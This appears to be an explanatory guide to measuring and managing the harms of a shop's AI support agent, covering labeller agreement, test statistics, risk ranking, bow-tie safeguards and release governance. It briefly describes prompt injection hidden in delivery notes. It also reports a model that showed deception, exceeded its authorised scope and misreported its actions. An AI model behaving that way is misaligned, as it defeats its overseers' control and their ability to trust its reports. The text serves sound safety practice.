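The two labellers agree on 80 of the 100 replies, but some of that agreement would happen even if they labelled at random. Each calls 30% of replies harmful, so by chance both would say "harmful" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "harmless" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

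Calling a kappa of 0.52 "moderate", as people often do, doesn't establish whether a measurement is good enough for a decision. Kappa also drops sharply when a harm is rare. If both colleagues had called the same two replies harmful and the same 78 harmless, and each alone had still called 10 others harmful, they would again agree on 80%, but kappa would be about 0.05. The team should therefore publish the whole table. The table also shows how much the estimated rate depends on the labellers, since with the original labels 20% of replies are harmful if both must agree and 40% if one is enough.

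The 20 disputed replies are the most useful part of the exercise, so the team should ask both colleagues to explain their labels before anyone changes them. Suppose the agent told a customer, "Well done, you found the returns page!" If A thought the guidelines covered only insults and B thought they covered tone, the definition is unclear. The team can add this reply to the guidelines as an example and have both people label a fresh set. If they now agree much more, the definition was probably the main problem. Sometimes the disagreement has a simpler cause, such as a tired labeller or a missing part of the conversation.

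If two labellers both understand the guideline and can explain each other's reasoning but still disagree, they probably have different values. Labeller B may find the praise humiliating because shop assistants have talked to her that way for years, while labeller A finds it friendly. The evidence for a difference in values is stronger if the split follows age, with most older labellers on one side. Adding a third labeller to break the tie might let the majority outvote the people the test is about. It is better to report the rates for older and younger labellers separately and let whoever is responsible for the product decide openly whose judgement counts.

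A clearer guideline can also hide a difference of values. Wallach and colleagues mention two widely used tests for stereotypes whose labellers had to decide for themselves what counts as a stereotype, including whether a true generalisation about a group does. A rule that true generalisations don't count would probably raise kappa, because all the labellers would follow it. People in the group might still object to the rule, so the team should show it to some of them before treating the higher kappa as progress.

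### What 300 clean tests prove

For the data leak, the team runs 300 test conversations and finds no disclosures. This does not prove that the agent never leaks customer data. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A simple calculation can account for the number of patients or conversations.

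Let *p* be the true share of conversations in which the agent discloses another customer's data. A single test comes back clean with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, all *n* of them come back clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes, and by convention the upper limit is the *p* at which its probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

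Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is the rule of three. With 300 tests, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. Without the approximation, it is 0.99%.

A rate of 1% would mean 500 disclosures in 50,000 conversations a month, so the clean result is compatible with anything from none to about 500 cases a month. If the rate were 1% or higher, the team would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no disclosures. This doesn't mean that 500 cases are likely, or that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 1%.

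To rule out smaller numbers, the team needs many more tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean ones it takes at different rates, and the monthly figures here apply them to the shop:

| Disclosures a month | Rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 299 |
| 50 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 5 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If the agent disclosed data 50 times a month, 300 tests would still detect no disclosures about 74% of the time. But if it disclosed data in 5% of conversations, the tests would almost certainly detect at least one. Kaur similarly argues that AI safety tests in general can be good evidence about common harms and very poor evidence about rare ones.

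The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the team wrote 30 scripts, each in ten versions. If the agent handles one version safely, it will probably handle the other nine safely too, so they add less information than nine new scripts would. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per script and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 tests provide as much information as about 158 independent tests. The bound rises to roughly 1.9%, or 950 cases a month. Kaur regards this as an approximation and recommends a model that accounts for the correlation directly.

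It also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the agent confuses accounts only when two customers share an address, and every test customer lives alone, the team could run a million tests without finding the fault. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This weakens conclusions about ordinary use, though the prompts may still resemble deliberate attacks. The shop should draw its test cases from real conversations, with personal details removed, and add a separate set of attacks whose results are reported separately.

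The same arithmetic applies to parts of the test. If only 30 of the 300 conversations were in Spanish, the upper bound for Spanish is about 10%, even if the overall figure is much lower.

After a certain point, it makes more sense to improve the tests than to add more. The team can make a copy of the agent with a deliberate leak and see whether the tests catch it. If they miss it, a clean result for the real agent is very weak evidence that it doesn't leak. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. A skilled tester who adapts each question to the last answer may also find a leak that fixed scripts miss, but those questions are not independent, so a hundred of them in one attack count as a single trial.

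The team could accurately report, "We tested 300 independent conversations that matched our usual mix of requests and found no disclosures. This is compatible with a rate of up to 1%, or about 500 cases a month. We did not test shared addresses or deliberate attacks."

### Choosing the flattering number

A team can run good tests and still mislead people with them. According to a review by Deng and colleagues, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then tried to justify their model with the ones they had picked. The review says later studies still find that people misuse these tools because they have a limited understanding of fairness.

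The choice of measure matters because two reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the shop's tool for sorting job applications shortlists 40 of 100 younger applicants and 40 of 100 older ones. The overall shortlisting rates are equal. But suppose 40 of the younger applicants and 60 of the older ones are qualified, and the tool shortlists 36 qualified applicants from each group. A qualified younger applicant then has a 90% chance of being shortlisted, and a qualified older one has a 60% chance. Anyone who reports only the overall rates hides this difference, perhaps without knowing it.

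The more measures a team tries, the more likely a bad system is to pass one by luck. If the system has a 10% chance of passing any one test by accident, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The real figure would usually be lower because measures that use the same data tend to overlap, but the team would still be tempted to report only the tests the system passed. The remedy is to write down the main measure, the reason for choosing it and the acceptable result before running any tests. The team can still explore other measures afterwards, as long as it reports all of them.

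The opposite mistake is to treat a harm as absent because nobody has measured it. In the interviews about representational harms, some practitioners had colleagues who thought that models with safety training were so unlikely to produce demeaning text that measuring it was pointless. Others often gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't already know how to fix. Both are understandable when time is short, but readers of a final report that lists no problem can't tell that nobody measured it.

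A lack of complaints is also weak evidence, especially for the data leak, because the person whose address the agent reveals isn't in the conversation and may never find out. The team's report should therefore list every harm the team identified and mark the ones it didn't measure as "not measured". When the team ranks the harms by priority, it should treat those as unknown rather than zero.

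## Ranking harms and choosing safeguards

The shop's team now has a list of harms, with rates next to some and "not measured" next to others. It can't deal with all of them this month, so it has to rank them and then decide what to do about each.

### How 35 developers at IBM ranked risks

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, studied how developers of AI agents make these choices. They recruited 35 developers from different product teams at the technology company IBM, all of whom had some experience of dealing with an agent's risks. Seven worked on customer support, like the shop's team. The study had three parts:

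1. **Questionnaire.** Developers described their product and chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list of eight, such as fairness and accountability. Under each chosen principle, they rated how relevant several agent risks were to their product.
2. **Ranking exercise.** The researchers randomly picked five of the risks that a developer had rated as relevant. In an online interview of about an hour, the developer put them in order of importance and explained the choice of first and last place.
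3. **Bow-tie exercise.** The developer chose one of these risks that their team had tried to reduce, and drew a diagram of its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against both.

The researchers then grouped the answers into themes and counted how many developers raised each one. Inaccuracy was the most common worry, raised by 19 developers, because an agent's mistakes build up over many steps. Sixteen were concerned about actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 about leaks of confidential or personal information, and ten about attacks on or damage to the tools and data an agent uses. Eight mentioned agents breaking their own rules, eight mentioned results that nobody could reproduce, and eight mentioned unclear responsibility for what an agent does. Fewer mentioned errors that spread between components (seven), growing delays (four) and unauthorised use (three).

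Nine developers said agents were too new for established practices, expertise or clear responsibilities to exist, so they relied on their own judgement. One said there were no senior colleagues to ask because so few people had built agents. About eight developers, possibly including some of the nine, found it hard to separate real risks from hype.

The table shows what developers considered when they ranked their five risks.

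| Consideration | Developers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | A team can't easily fix a result that it can't reproduce |
| Robustness of the model, tools and design | 14 | Larger models made fewer faulty tool calls, so one team worried less about them |
| User adoption | 13 | Repeated steps frustrate users |
| Existing data protection and data flows | 13 | A check already in place lowers the risk |
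| Failures after release | 12 | A wrong answer about a credit card could cost users heavily |
| Regulatory compliance | 11 | Breaking a data protection law could lead to a fine |
| Fit with business objectives | 9 | Clients always ask about the exposure of ID numbers |
| Difficulty of reducing the risk | 9 | Nobody fully understands how to stop an agent leaking data |

The last row shows that developers gave a risk higher priority when they did not know how to reduce it, and lower priority when the solution looked straightforward. This makes some sense because hard problems need an early start, but it could leave an easy fix undone for months. A team should probably make its easiest fixes right away and rank only the remaining risks.

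Developers also described what kept them from reducing risks. The most common obstacle was engineering effort, which 22 developers mentioned, because safeguards add complexity to an already complicated system and need maintenance as new attacks appear. Fifteen had limited ownership of a risk, often because another team had built the component that caused it. Others mentioned worse agent performance (12), competing business priorities (10), time pressure (9), higher running costs (6) and teams with different priorities (6). One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the team responsible for the tool did not consider a priority.

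### How firm the finding is

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers ranked risks by an unspoken model of business success. Developers considered risks to the product first and wider harms, such as job losses and damage to users' privacy, later, if at all.

The design of the exercise partly explains this result. Developers could only rank a risk if it belonged to one of the three principles they had chosen. According to the paper's appendix, 24 of the 35 developers chose performance and testing, three chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, and two chose fairness. So 30 of them never had the chance to rank discrimination or job losses. The developers' choice of principles is still good evidence of what they had in mind, but few of them compared a wider harm with a product failure and decided that it mattered less.

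The conclusion about privacy is more doubtful. Eighteen developers chose privacy and security as a main concern. The appendix lists each person's five risks, apparently in ranked order, since the order fits what developers said in the interviews. If the order is a ranking, 13 of the 16 developers who included a leak of confidential information on their board put it first. They clearly cared about leaks, though one gave the clients' concern as the reason. A harm to people who are neither clients nor users might have ranked lower.

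All 35 developers had dealt with risks before, and all worked for one company, which had an AI ethics board and its own governance software. The counts could look quite different at a start-up or an online shop. The study also relies on the developers' own accounts of their work. Three of the researchers who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, although they discussed the themes with colleagues outside the company. A theme that came up nine times in open conversation may also have mattered to people who didn't mention it.

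### Should the product come first?

A team can reasonably start with the product, because it understands its own software and has the authority to change it. The shop's engineers can reduce wrong refunds this month, but they can do very little about the number of people who work in call centres. They can also measure refunds before and after a change to see whether it worked. Product failures also hurt people. The developer who worried about wrong answers on credit cards was thinking of both the product and its users.

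The argument is weaker than it looks, because what a team understands depends on what it paid attention to before. The shop has good figures on refunds because refunds appear in its accounts. Nobody has built a test for whether the agent serves people worse when they write in unusual ways, so the shop understands that harm poorly and keeps ranking it below refunds. Control raises a similar problem, because a harm that arises between two teams may have no owner if each team deals only with what it controls. One IBM developer described regulatory matters as "not really my concern" and left them to the organisation.

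Putting the product first also favours people whose complaints reach the company. The people who set priorities are often not the ones who would suffer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies most responsible for addressing them.

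Evidence from whole companies is similar but harder to interpret. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, checked public documents from 200 large companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They found no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many of the 100 largest companies acknowledged it. The rank correlation was −0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. However, companies may manage risks that they don't write about, and some of the most severe risks, such as the concentration of power, have little to do with products like a shop's chatbot. The 100 largest companies acknowledged discrimination most often, at 41%, so their public statements don't simply follow the order Lee and colleagues found among developers.

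A team can reasonably consider how much control it has over the product when choosing which tasks to take on, but not when judging how much a harm matters. The shop's team could first rank harms by what they do to people, then mark which ones it can reduce itself and which it must pass on.

### Ranking by what happens to people

Human rights practice has a method for this. In 2011 the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed a set of Guiding Principles on business and human rights, which are not legally binding. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) explains how to apply them. "Risk" here means a risk to people, which the guide separates from any risk to the company. Severity depends on three things:

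- **Scale** is how grave the harm is for those who suffer it.
- **Scope** is how many people suffer it, now or later.
- **Remediability** is how far anyone can restore those people to a situation at least as good as before. Money counts only to the extent that it can do this.

A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. Likelihood matters for harms that have not happened yet, but low likelihood alone is not a reason to give a severe harm lower priority. Companies should also act early when a delay would make a harm harder to repair, and pay particular attention to vulnerable groups. The ranking only decides the order of work, so companies still have to deal with the less severe harms afterwards.

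The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied these criteria to AI in its February 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. It gives an example of each: for large scale, an AI system that determines the length of prison sentences; for wide scope, biased recommendations that lead a government to cancel financial aid for thousands of families; and for harm beyond remedy, a chatbot that recommends self-harm. The OECD gives likelihood somewhat more weight than the United Nations does. If a system has one rare but severe risk and one common but mild one, the company should monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

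In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI companies use the United Nations criteria instead of inventing new ones. A retailer or bank that buys an AI system may already know these criteria from other work, so it would share a common language with the developer. Allison-Hope and colleagues also note that neither the EU's AI Act nor NIST's framework refers to the United Nations principles. They draw on long professional experience, and four of the five have worked at Google, but they do not compare teams that used the criteria with teams that didn't.

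### Three harms, two orders

Suppose the shop's AI agent causes three kinds of harm each month. It gets 1,000 refunds wrong, and each costs the shop $40 to fix. It reveals a customer's home address to someone else ten times, and each disclosure costs $500 in staff work and legal advice. It also gives 4,000 people worse answers because of how they write, perhaps as a result of dyslexia or still learning English, and each case costs the shop about $1 in extra support. All the figures are invented, and in the example, the ten disclosures are the team's assumption.

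| Harm | Cases a month | Cost per case | Total cost | Rank by cost | Rank by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 1,000 | $40 | $40,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Disclosure of a home address | 10 (assumed) | $500 | $5,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Worse service because of how someone writes | 4,000 | $1 | $4,000 | 3 | 2 |

By cost, refunds come first by a wide margin. To rank the harms by severity, the team has to ask what happens to the people:

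| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can the shop put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | Usually small, but serious for someone who needs the money for food or rent | 1,000 people | Mostly, by paying what it owes, if it finds the error soon |
| Disclosure of a home address | Possibly very grave, for example if a violent former partner learns where someone lives | 10 people | No, because nobody can make the other person forget the address |
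| Worse service because of how someone writes | Small each time, but it falls repeatedly on the same groups | 4,000 people | In part, but some people will have given up without complaining |

Disclosures come first because they could be very serious and the shop can't undo them. The $500 covers the shop's response and reflects almost none of the harm to the customer. Worse service comes second because it affects more people than wrong refunds do, and the shop can't easily find them afterwards. This ranking is less clear-cut, since somebody could reasonably argue that losing $40 is worse than getting a poor answer. The team should ask some of the people affected before it decides.

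Ranking by severity offers no formula for weighing ten grave harms against 4,000 mild ones, which is a real weakness. A colleague can also move almost anything to the top by imagining a terrible outcome. For example, a wrong refund could lead to a missed rent payment and then to an eviction. It helps to require a believable chain of events from the agent's action to the harm, and to compare the usual outcomes as well as the worst ones. Ranking by cost also involves a judgement, even though it looks more objective. It assumes that a harm matters only as much as it costs the shop.

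The two rankings may lead to less disagreement than the tables would make you expect, because the harm ranked first doesn't necessarily get the largest share of the budget. Hiding addresses from the agent might take an engineer two days, and the team can then spend the rest of the month on refunds.

### Why the tests cannot confirm the ten disclosures

The team's 300 clean tests are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 500 disclosures in 50,000 monthly conversations, so the assumed ten is only one possibility. For different true numbers of disclosures, the table shows how likely 300 independent tests are to all come back clean, and what the disclosures would cost at $500 each.

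| True number a month | Chance that all 300 tests are clean | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 |
| 10 | 94% | $5,000 |
| 80 | 62% | $40,000 |
| 500 | 5% | $250,000 |

At 80 disclosures a month, they would cost as much as the wrong refunds, and the team's tests would still have found none more often than not. So the ranking by cost depends on how many disclosures there are, which the team can't determine from the tests. The ranking by severity is steadier, since disclosures stay at the top whether there are ten or 500. If there are actually none, the team will have started with a harm that never happens, but it has no good evidence of that.

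Running more of the same tests would be slow, since the team would need about 15,000 clean ones to rule out more than ten disclosures a month. It makes more sense to check the agent's real replies against the account records, as the team did in its tests. Some mismatches will be harmless, such as a gift sent to a relative. Until somebody has made this check, the team should keep the word "assumed" next to the ten wherever it appears.

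### Drawing a bow-tie

Once the team knows which harm to address first, it has to find places to intervene. Bow-tie analysis is a simple way to do this, and Lee and colleagues used it in the third part of their study. The diagram puts one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive safeguards sit between the causes and the event to make it less likely, while protective safeguards sit between the event and its consequences to limit the damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the method as a combination of two older ones: a fault tree, which traces an event back to its causes, and an event tree, which follows it forward to its consequences.

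The method comes from industries where accidents can kill people. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies it to a dam whose operators lose control of a spillway gate. Software faults, wrong settings and malicious commands can each cause that loss of control. Preventive safeguards include spare sensors and checks on incoming commands. If these fail, operators can still move the gate by hand and follow emergency procedures.

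For the shop, the event in the middle is "The agent shows someone another customer's home address." The left side might look like this:

| Cause | Preventive safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent confuses two customers with the same name | The order system opens only the account of the person who logged in, whatever the agent requests |
| Someone pretends to be the customer | The customer enters a code sent to their phone or email before the agent can open an order |
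| An attacker hides instructions to the agent in a delivery note | Software treats notes as text to display and removes anything that looks like a command |
| A gift buyer asks where the parcel went, and the recipient has moved | The agent confirms delivery without giving the new address |
| Any of these, or a cause nobody has thought of | Software checks each reply before sending it and hides all but the last part of any address |

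The right side starts from the assumption that all of this has failed:

| Consequence | Protective safeguard |
|---|---|
| Someone goes to the customer's home | A trained member of staff warns the customer quickly and asks what help they need |
| Someone uses the address to take over the account | The shop blocks refunds and address changes until the customer confirms their identity |
| The agent reveals more addresses before anybody notices | An alert goes to an engineer, who can switch off order lookups within minutes |
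| The customer never finds out | The shop keeps a record of affected accounts, and the lawyer decides whom it must notify |

The team should look for safeguards that could fail together. Suppose 100 conversations a month would end in a disclosure without safeguards, and two safeguards would each catch 90% of these on their own. If they fail independently, the first misses ten cases and the second catches nine of those, leaving one. If both miss the same ten cases, the second safeguard adds nothing. This could easily happen if both are instructions in the agent's prompt. An IBM developer pointed out that agents can violate such rules, so "the constraints are not really constraints." The order system's restriction on accounts is stronger because it applies whatever the agent says.

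A safeguard that uses a second language model to check the first has a similar weakness. In the IBM study, 17 developers worried that their safeguards were themselves inconsistent, often because they depended on the same kind of technology. The check can still be useful, but the team should test how many planted disclosures it catches before relying on it.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, consider bow-tie analysis quick and simple, and see its focus on safeguards as an advantage, but they warn that it can oversimplify and that it is often only a record of what people already know. If nobody on the team has thought about gift buyers, starting from an empty diagram won't help them do so. The team should therefore take its causes from the list of harms it has already made, and show the diagram to someone who deals with fraud. It should also restrict access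 to the finished diagram, because a map of causes and safeguards would also help an attacker.

A team can quickly check its diagram by covering the left side. If little or nothing remains on the right, the team has planned as if the agent will never fail. A disclaimer alone is hardly better. One IBM developer whose team relied on a disclaimer called it "a crappy solution" and said it amounted to giving up.

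### When safeguards make the agent less useful

Developers in the IBM study used many kinds of safeguard. The examples from the shop are invented.

| Safeguard | Developers | What it might mean at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, answers or output formats | 15 | Every refund follows the same sequence |
| Checks on the agent's work | 14 | Software recalculates a refund before paying it |
| Ordinary software practice, such as backups and monitoring | 14 | Staff can take over if the order system fails |
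| Explanations and sources that users can see | 13 | The reply links to the returns policy |
| Filtering data that goes in or out | 11 | Software hides part of an address |
| Limits on access to data and tools | 9 | The agent sees only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Better models, settings and data | 9 | The team tests three models on real questions |
| Fewer or more narrowly defined tools | 8 | One tool tracks parcels and does nothing else |
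| Human approval | 7 | Staff confirm refunds above $100 |
| Help for users in stating what they want | 6 | The agent offers examples of requests |
| Easier or narrower goals | 5 | The agent handles returns but not legal complaints |
| Letting the agent review its work and retry | 5 | It looks up the order again if a total seems wrong |
| Time limits | 3 | It stops after two minutes and calls a colleague |

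Many of these work by limiting what makes the product an agent, such as its freedom to choose its own steps and tools. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent because it could adapt to unusual questions, but this made the results less repeatable, so the team now runs it as a predefined workflow. Another developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Lee and colleagues see this as the central tension in building agents, since companies make products more agentic and then make them less agentic to reduce the resulting risks.

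Safeguards vary in how much they reduce an agent's usefulness, and some increase it. When one team added checkpoints to long tasks, users no longer had to wait an hour before seeing any result. Another team showed customers where its banking agent's information came from because it expected this to increase their trust. A limit barely reduces usefulness if it removes something nobody needs. For example, a customer checking where a parcel is going will usually recognise the last part of their address, so the agent can hide the rest without becoming much less helpful. Strict limits would hinder a general assistant that has to handle unforeseen tasks more than a support agent with five common tasks.

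The shop can compare its options directly. Suppose 3,000 customers a month ask to change an address:

- **Remove the function.** If the agent can't open or change addresses, nearly all the causes on the left side disappear. Staff then handle 3,000 requests, which at four minutes each takes 200 hours a month.
- **Let staff approve each change.** This takes perhaps one minute per request, or 50 hours a month, but customers have to wait. Approving a change also won't stop the agent from revealing an address earlier in the conversation.
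- **Keep the function and hide addresses.** The agent can accept a new address but never displays a complete one. This needs a few days of engineering and little staff time afterwards.

The third option looks best for disclosures, provided that the software hides addresses reliably. It would not stop an impostor from redirecting a parcel, so the shop still needs the code sent to the customer's phone or email for that. The shop can give the agent more freedom with refunds, because it can usually reverse a wrong one. IBM developers described making actions reversible as one safeguard, although two of them noted that it doesn't work for every action. It doesn't work for revealing an address, for example.

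The OECD advises companies to weigh a safeguard against the other risks it might create and the benefits of using the system. This matters for the shop's third harm. A filter that blocks suspicious messages could protect addresses, but it may also react to unusual spelling or grammar and so give people still learning English even worse service. A code sent by text message shuts out customers without a working phone. The team should repeat its tests for worse service after adding such safeguards, and offer customers another way to prove their identity.

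The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* lists 2,206 safeguards from 47 published frameworks, but it does not show which ones organisations use or how well they work. Thirteen of the IBM developers said that mature safeguards for agents did not exist, ten struggled to assess their agent's risks, and six acknowledged that their safeguards reduced a risk without removing it. A team that picks a safeguard from a list should treat it as unproven until the team has measured the harm with and without it.

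### Describing what remains

Even with these safeguards, the agent might occasionally reveal an address. The team should describe this residual risk in terms that people outside engineering can judge. A manager would learn much more from the following description than from "Risk reduced from high to medium": "The agent no longer displays complete addresses. Someone with access to a customer's email could still get past the code. We assumed there were ten disclosures a month before the change and have not confirmed that number. We will check every reply for the next four weeks."

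The description should not claim more than the team knows. If the team estimated that hiding addresses prevents 90% of disclosures and reported that one a month remains, that figure would be a guess about the safeguard multiplied by an assumption about the harm. Readers who hadn't seen the calculation would take it for a measurement.

The team also needs to decide in advance when it would stop deployment. The OECD advises companies to cease deployment responsibly when severe harms are happening or significant ones are imminent, until they can manage the risk sufficiently. The shop could switch off order lookups after one confirmed disclosure until an engineer has found the cause, but only record a wrong refund in the weekly report. Agreeing on this is easier before the release than during an incident, when every hour without order lookups means longer queues.

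Somebody with the authority to accept the residual risk must then decide whether to release the agent. Even with that person's approval, the United Nations principles require the shop to provide a remedy if it harms a customer, including when it could not have avoided the harm. The shop should therefore have staff and money ready to help the next customer whose address is exposed, even if it expects that to happen only once a year.

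## Getting a decision in an organisation that rewards speed

The shop's team has described the risk that remains after its safeguards, and somebody has to decide what to do with the new version of the agent. There are at least six options, several of which let the product go ahead in some form. But in a meeting two days before the planned launch, the discussion easily narrows to "Are we launching or not?" Anyone with a concern then has to argue for cancelling the product, which few people want to do over a risk they can't prove.

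The table shows one way the shop could assign them. It is a proposal, not a research finding, and a company with its own review board would divide the work differently.

| Decision | Who can make it | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The product manager, within limits set by a director | The agent met thresholds that the team chose before testing, and somebody with authority has accepted the remaining risk |
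| Release with conditions | The product manager, with the agreement of whoever must meet the conditions | Each condition has an owner, a date and a consequence if nobody meets it |
| Limited release | The product manager and the head of customer support | The team can detect the harm quickly and help anyone affected, and the first customers resemble the rest |
| Redesign | The product manager and the lead engineer | The harm has a cause that the team can name and change |
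| Escalate | Anyone on the team | What the open question is, who disagrees and when the decision is due |
| Stop | The engineer on duty for a pause, a director for a cancellation | A severe harm has happened or looks imminent, or the agent missed a threshold and nobody can fix it in time |

Escalating a concern should require much less evidence than releasing a product. An escalation takes perhaps half an hour of a senior colleague's time, while a release exposes customers to whatever the team has missed. If a designer has to prove a harm before she can escalate it, the team will mostly escalate harms that have already happened.

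A limited release can supply evidence that tests could not. Suppose the shop gives the new version to a random 5% of customers for a month, or about 2,500 conversations, and checks every reply against the account records. If it finds no disclosed addresses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.12%, or about 60 disclosures a month at full volume, compared with 500 after the 300 tests. But the trial still exposes customers to risk. If the safeguards did nothing and the assumed ten disclosures a month were right, the trial would have about a 39% chance of revealing at least one address.

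### How review bodies work

In some companies, a product manager can't release a risky product without a review. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes how this works from the reviewers' side. It draws on interviews between February and July 2023 with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Most were engineers or product and project managers, and five were contractors or volunteers.

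At the companies with established procedures, legal and policy staff flagged high-risk products, which then had to pass several checkpoints, each with a named reviewer. Product teams submitted risk assessments and test results. Senior leaders apparently read these closely and sometimes asked whether a team had picked its most flattering data. The ethics staff then agreed on changes with the product team. Essential changes had to be made before release, while those that would take longer got a lower priority and a later date.

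These reviews were often optional at first, and ethics staff went from team to team asking people to take part. Leaders made them compulsory later, once the reviewers had some practice and the product teams knew what to expect. It also helped to attach them to the privacy, security and accessibility reviews that teams already had to pass. The shop could likewise start by adding two questions about the agent to its existing security review.

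Formal oversight has probably spread since those interviews, since Deng and colleagues found oversight committees in several recent studies.

### Where their authority ends

A compulsory review doesn't necessarily decide anything. One scientist joined an ethics review of a major product three months before its launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures.

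Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Measuring seldom interfered with plans, but fixing a problem could mean removing a feature or moving a date, and the product team made the final decision on both. In one case, an ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people might misuse it. The product team considered the feature an important selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Many interviewees knew little about how such negotiations ended.

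Several of them thought this division of labour was right. One said that a product manager also has to consider cost and the benefits to users, and that the ethics team's job is to explain how important its results are. This is reasonable if the product manager accepts responsibility for the outcome. However, a product manager who trusts that another team has dealt with ethics, as some told Smith and colleagues they did, may treat any review as approval. To prevent this, a review should end by naming the person who made the decision.

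Reviewers also depend on product teams for access to the systems they review. One product team didn't give the ethics staff a way to test the system as customers would experience it, so the staff had to write their own software to collect its output. At the shop, a reviewer who tested the agent without its connection to the order system wouldn't find out whether it discloses addresses.

Finally, a company can change what its review body does. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) describes Meta's plan, set out in internal documents, to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta replied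 that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human expertise for novel and complex issues. According to NPR, the documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Automating routine reviews could free people to spend more time on difficult ones. The weak point is deciding which products are low-risk. If that depends on a questionnaire the product team fills in, a team that has overlooked a harm will leave it out, and no human reviewer will see the product. A company could check for this by having people review a random sample of the automated approvals.

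Google's plan to move its AI responsibility team into its lobbying and policy department changes who the team reports to. Such a department may have good access to senior leaders. But its main job is to manage the company's relations with governments, so a reviewer there might hesitate to write down a problem that could embarrass the company in front of a regulator. Staff at the shop should similarly ask whether their own reviewers' manager also has a launch target.

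### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who makes decisions about the most serious risks. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership decides whether to approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in April 2025 that the advisory group can also ask for more evaluation or stronger protections before a release.

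In September 2026, OpenAI made two different decisions about its Astra models. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made Astra's release conditional on stronger safeguards.

The other decision was not to release a model. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October, and researchers had raised concerns during internal testing (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of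 deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

So a leading company can give up a planned launch because of its own tests, even when it is competing hard. The comparison with the earlier model probably helped. A manager can easily dismiss a prediction that something might go wrong, but will find it harder to justify giving customers a new version that tests worse than the old one. As a minimum standard, the shop could likewise refuse to release a version that reveals more addresses or gets more refunds wrong than the current one.

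The case is weaker evidence about harms that don't make the product worse for its buyers. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is dangerous and also a poor tool for a paying customer. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as ethical reasons to hold it back, and the decision doesn't show what the company would do if only people who don't buy the product were at risk.

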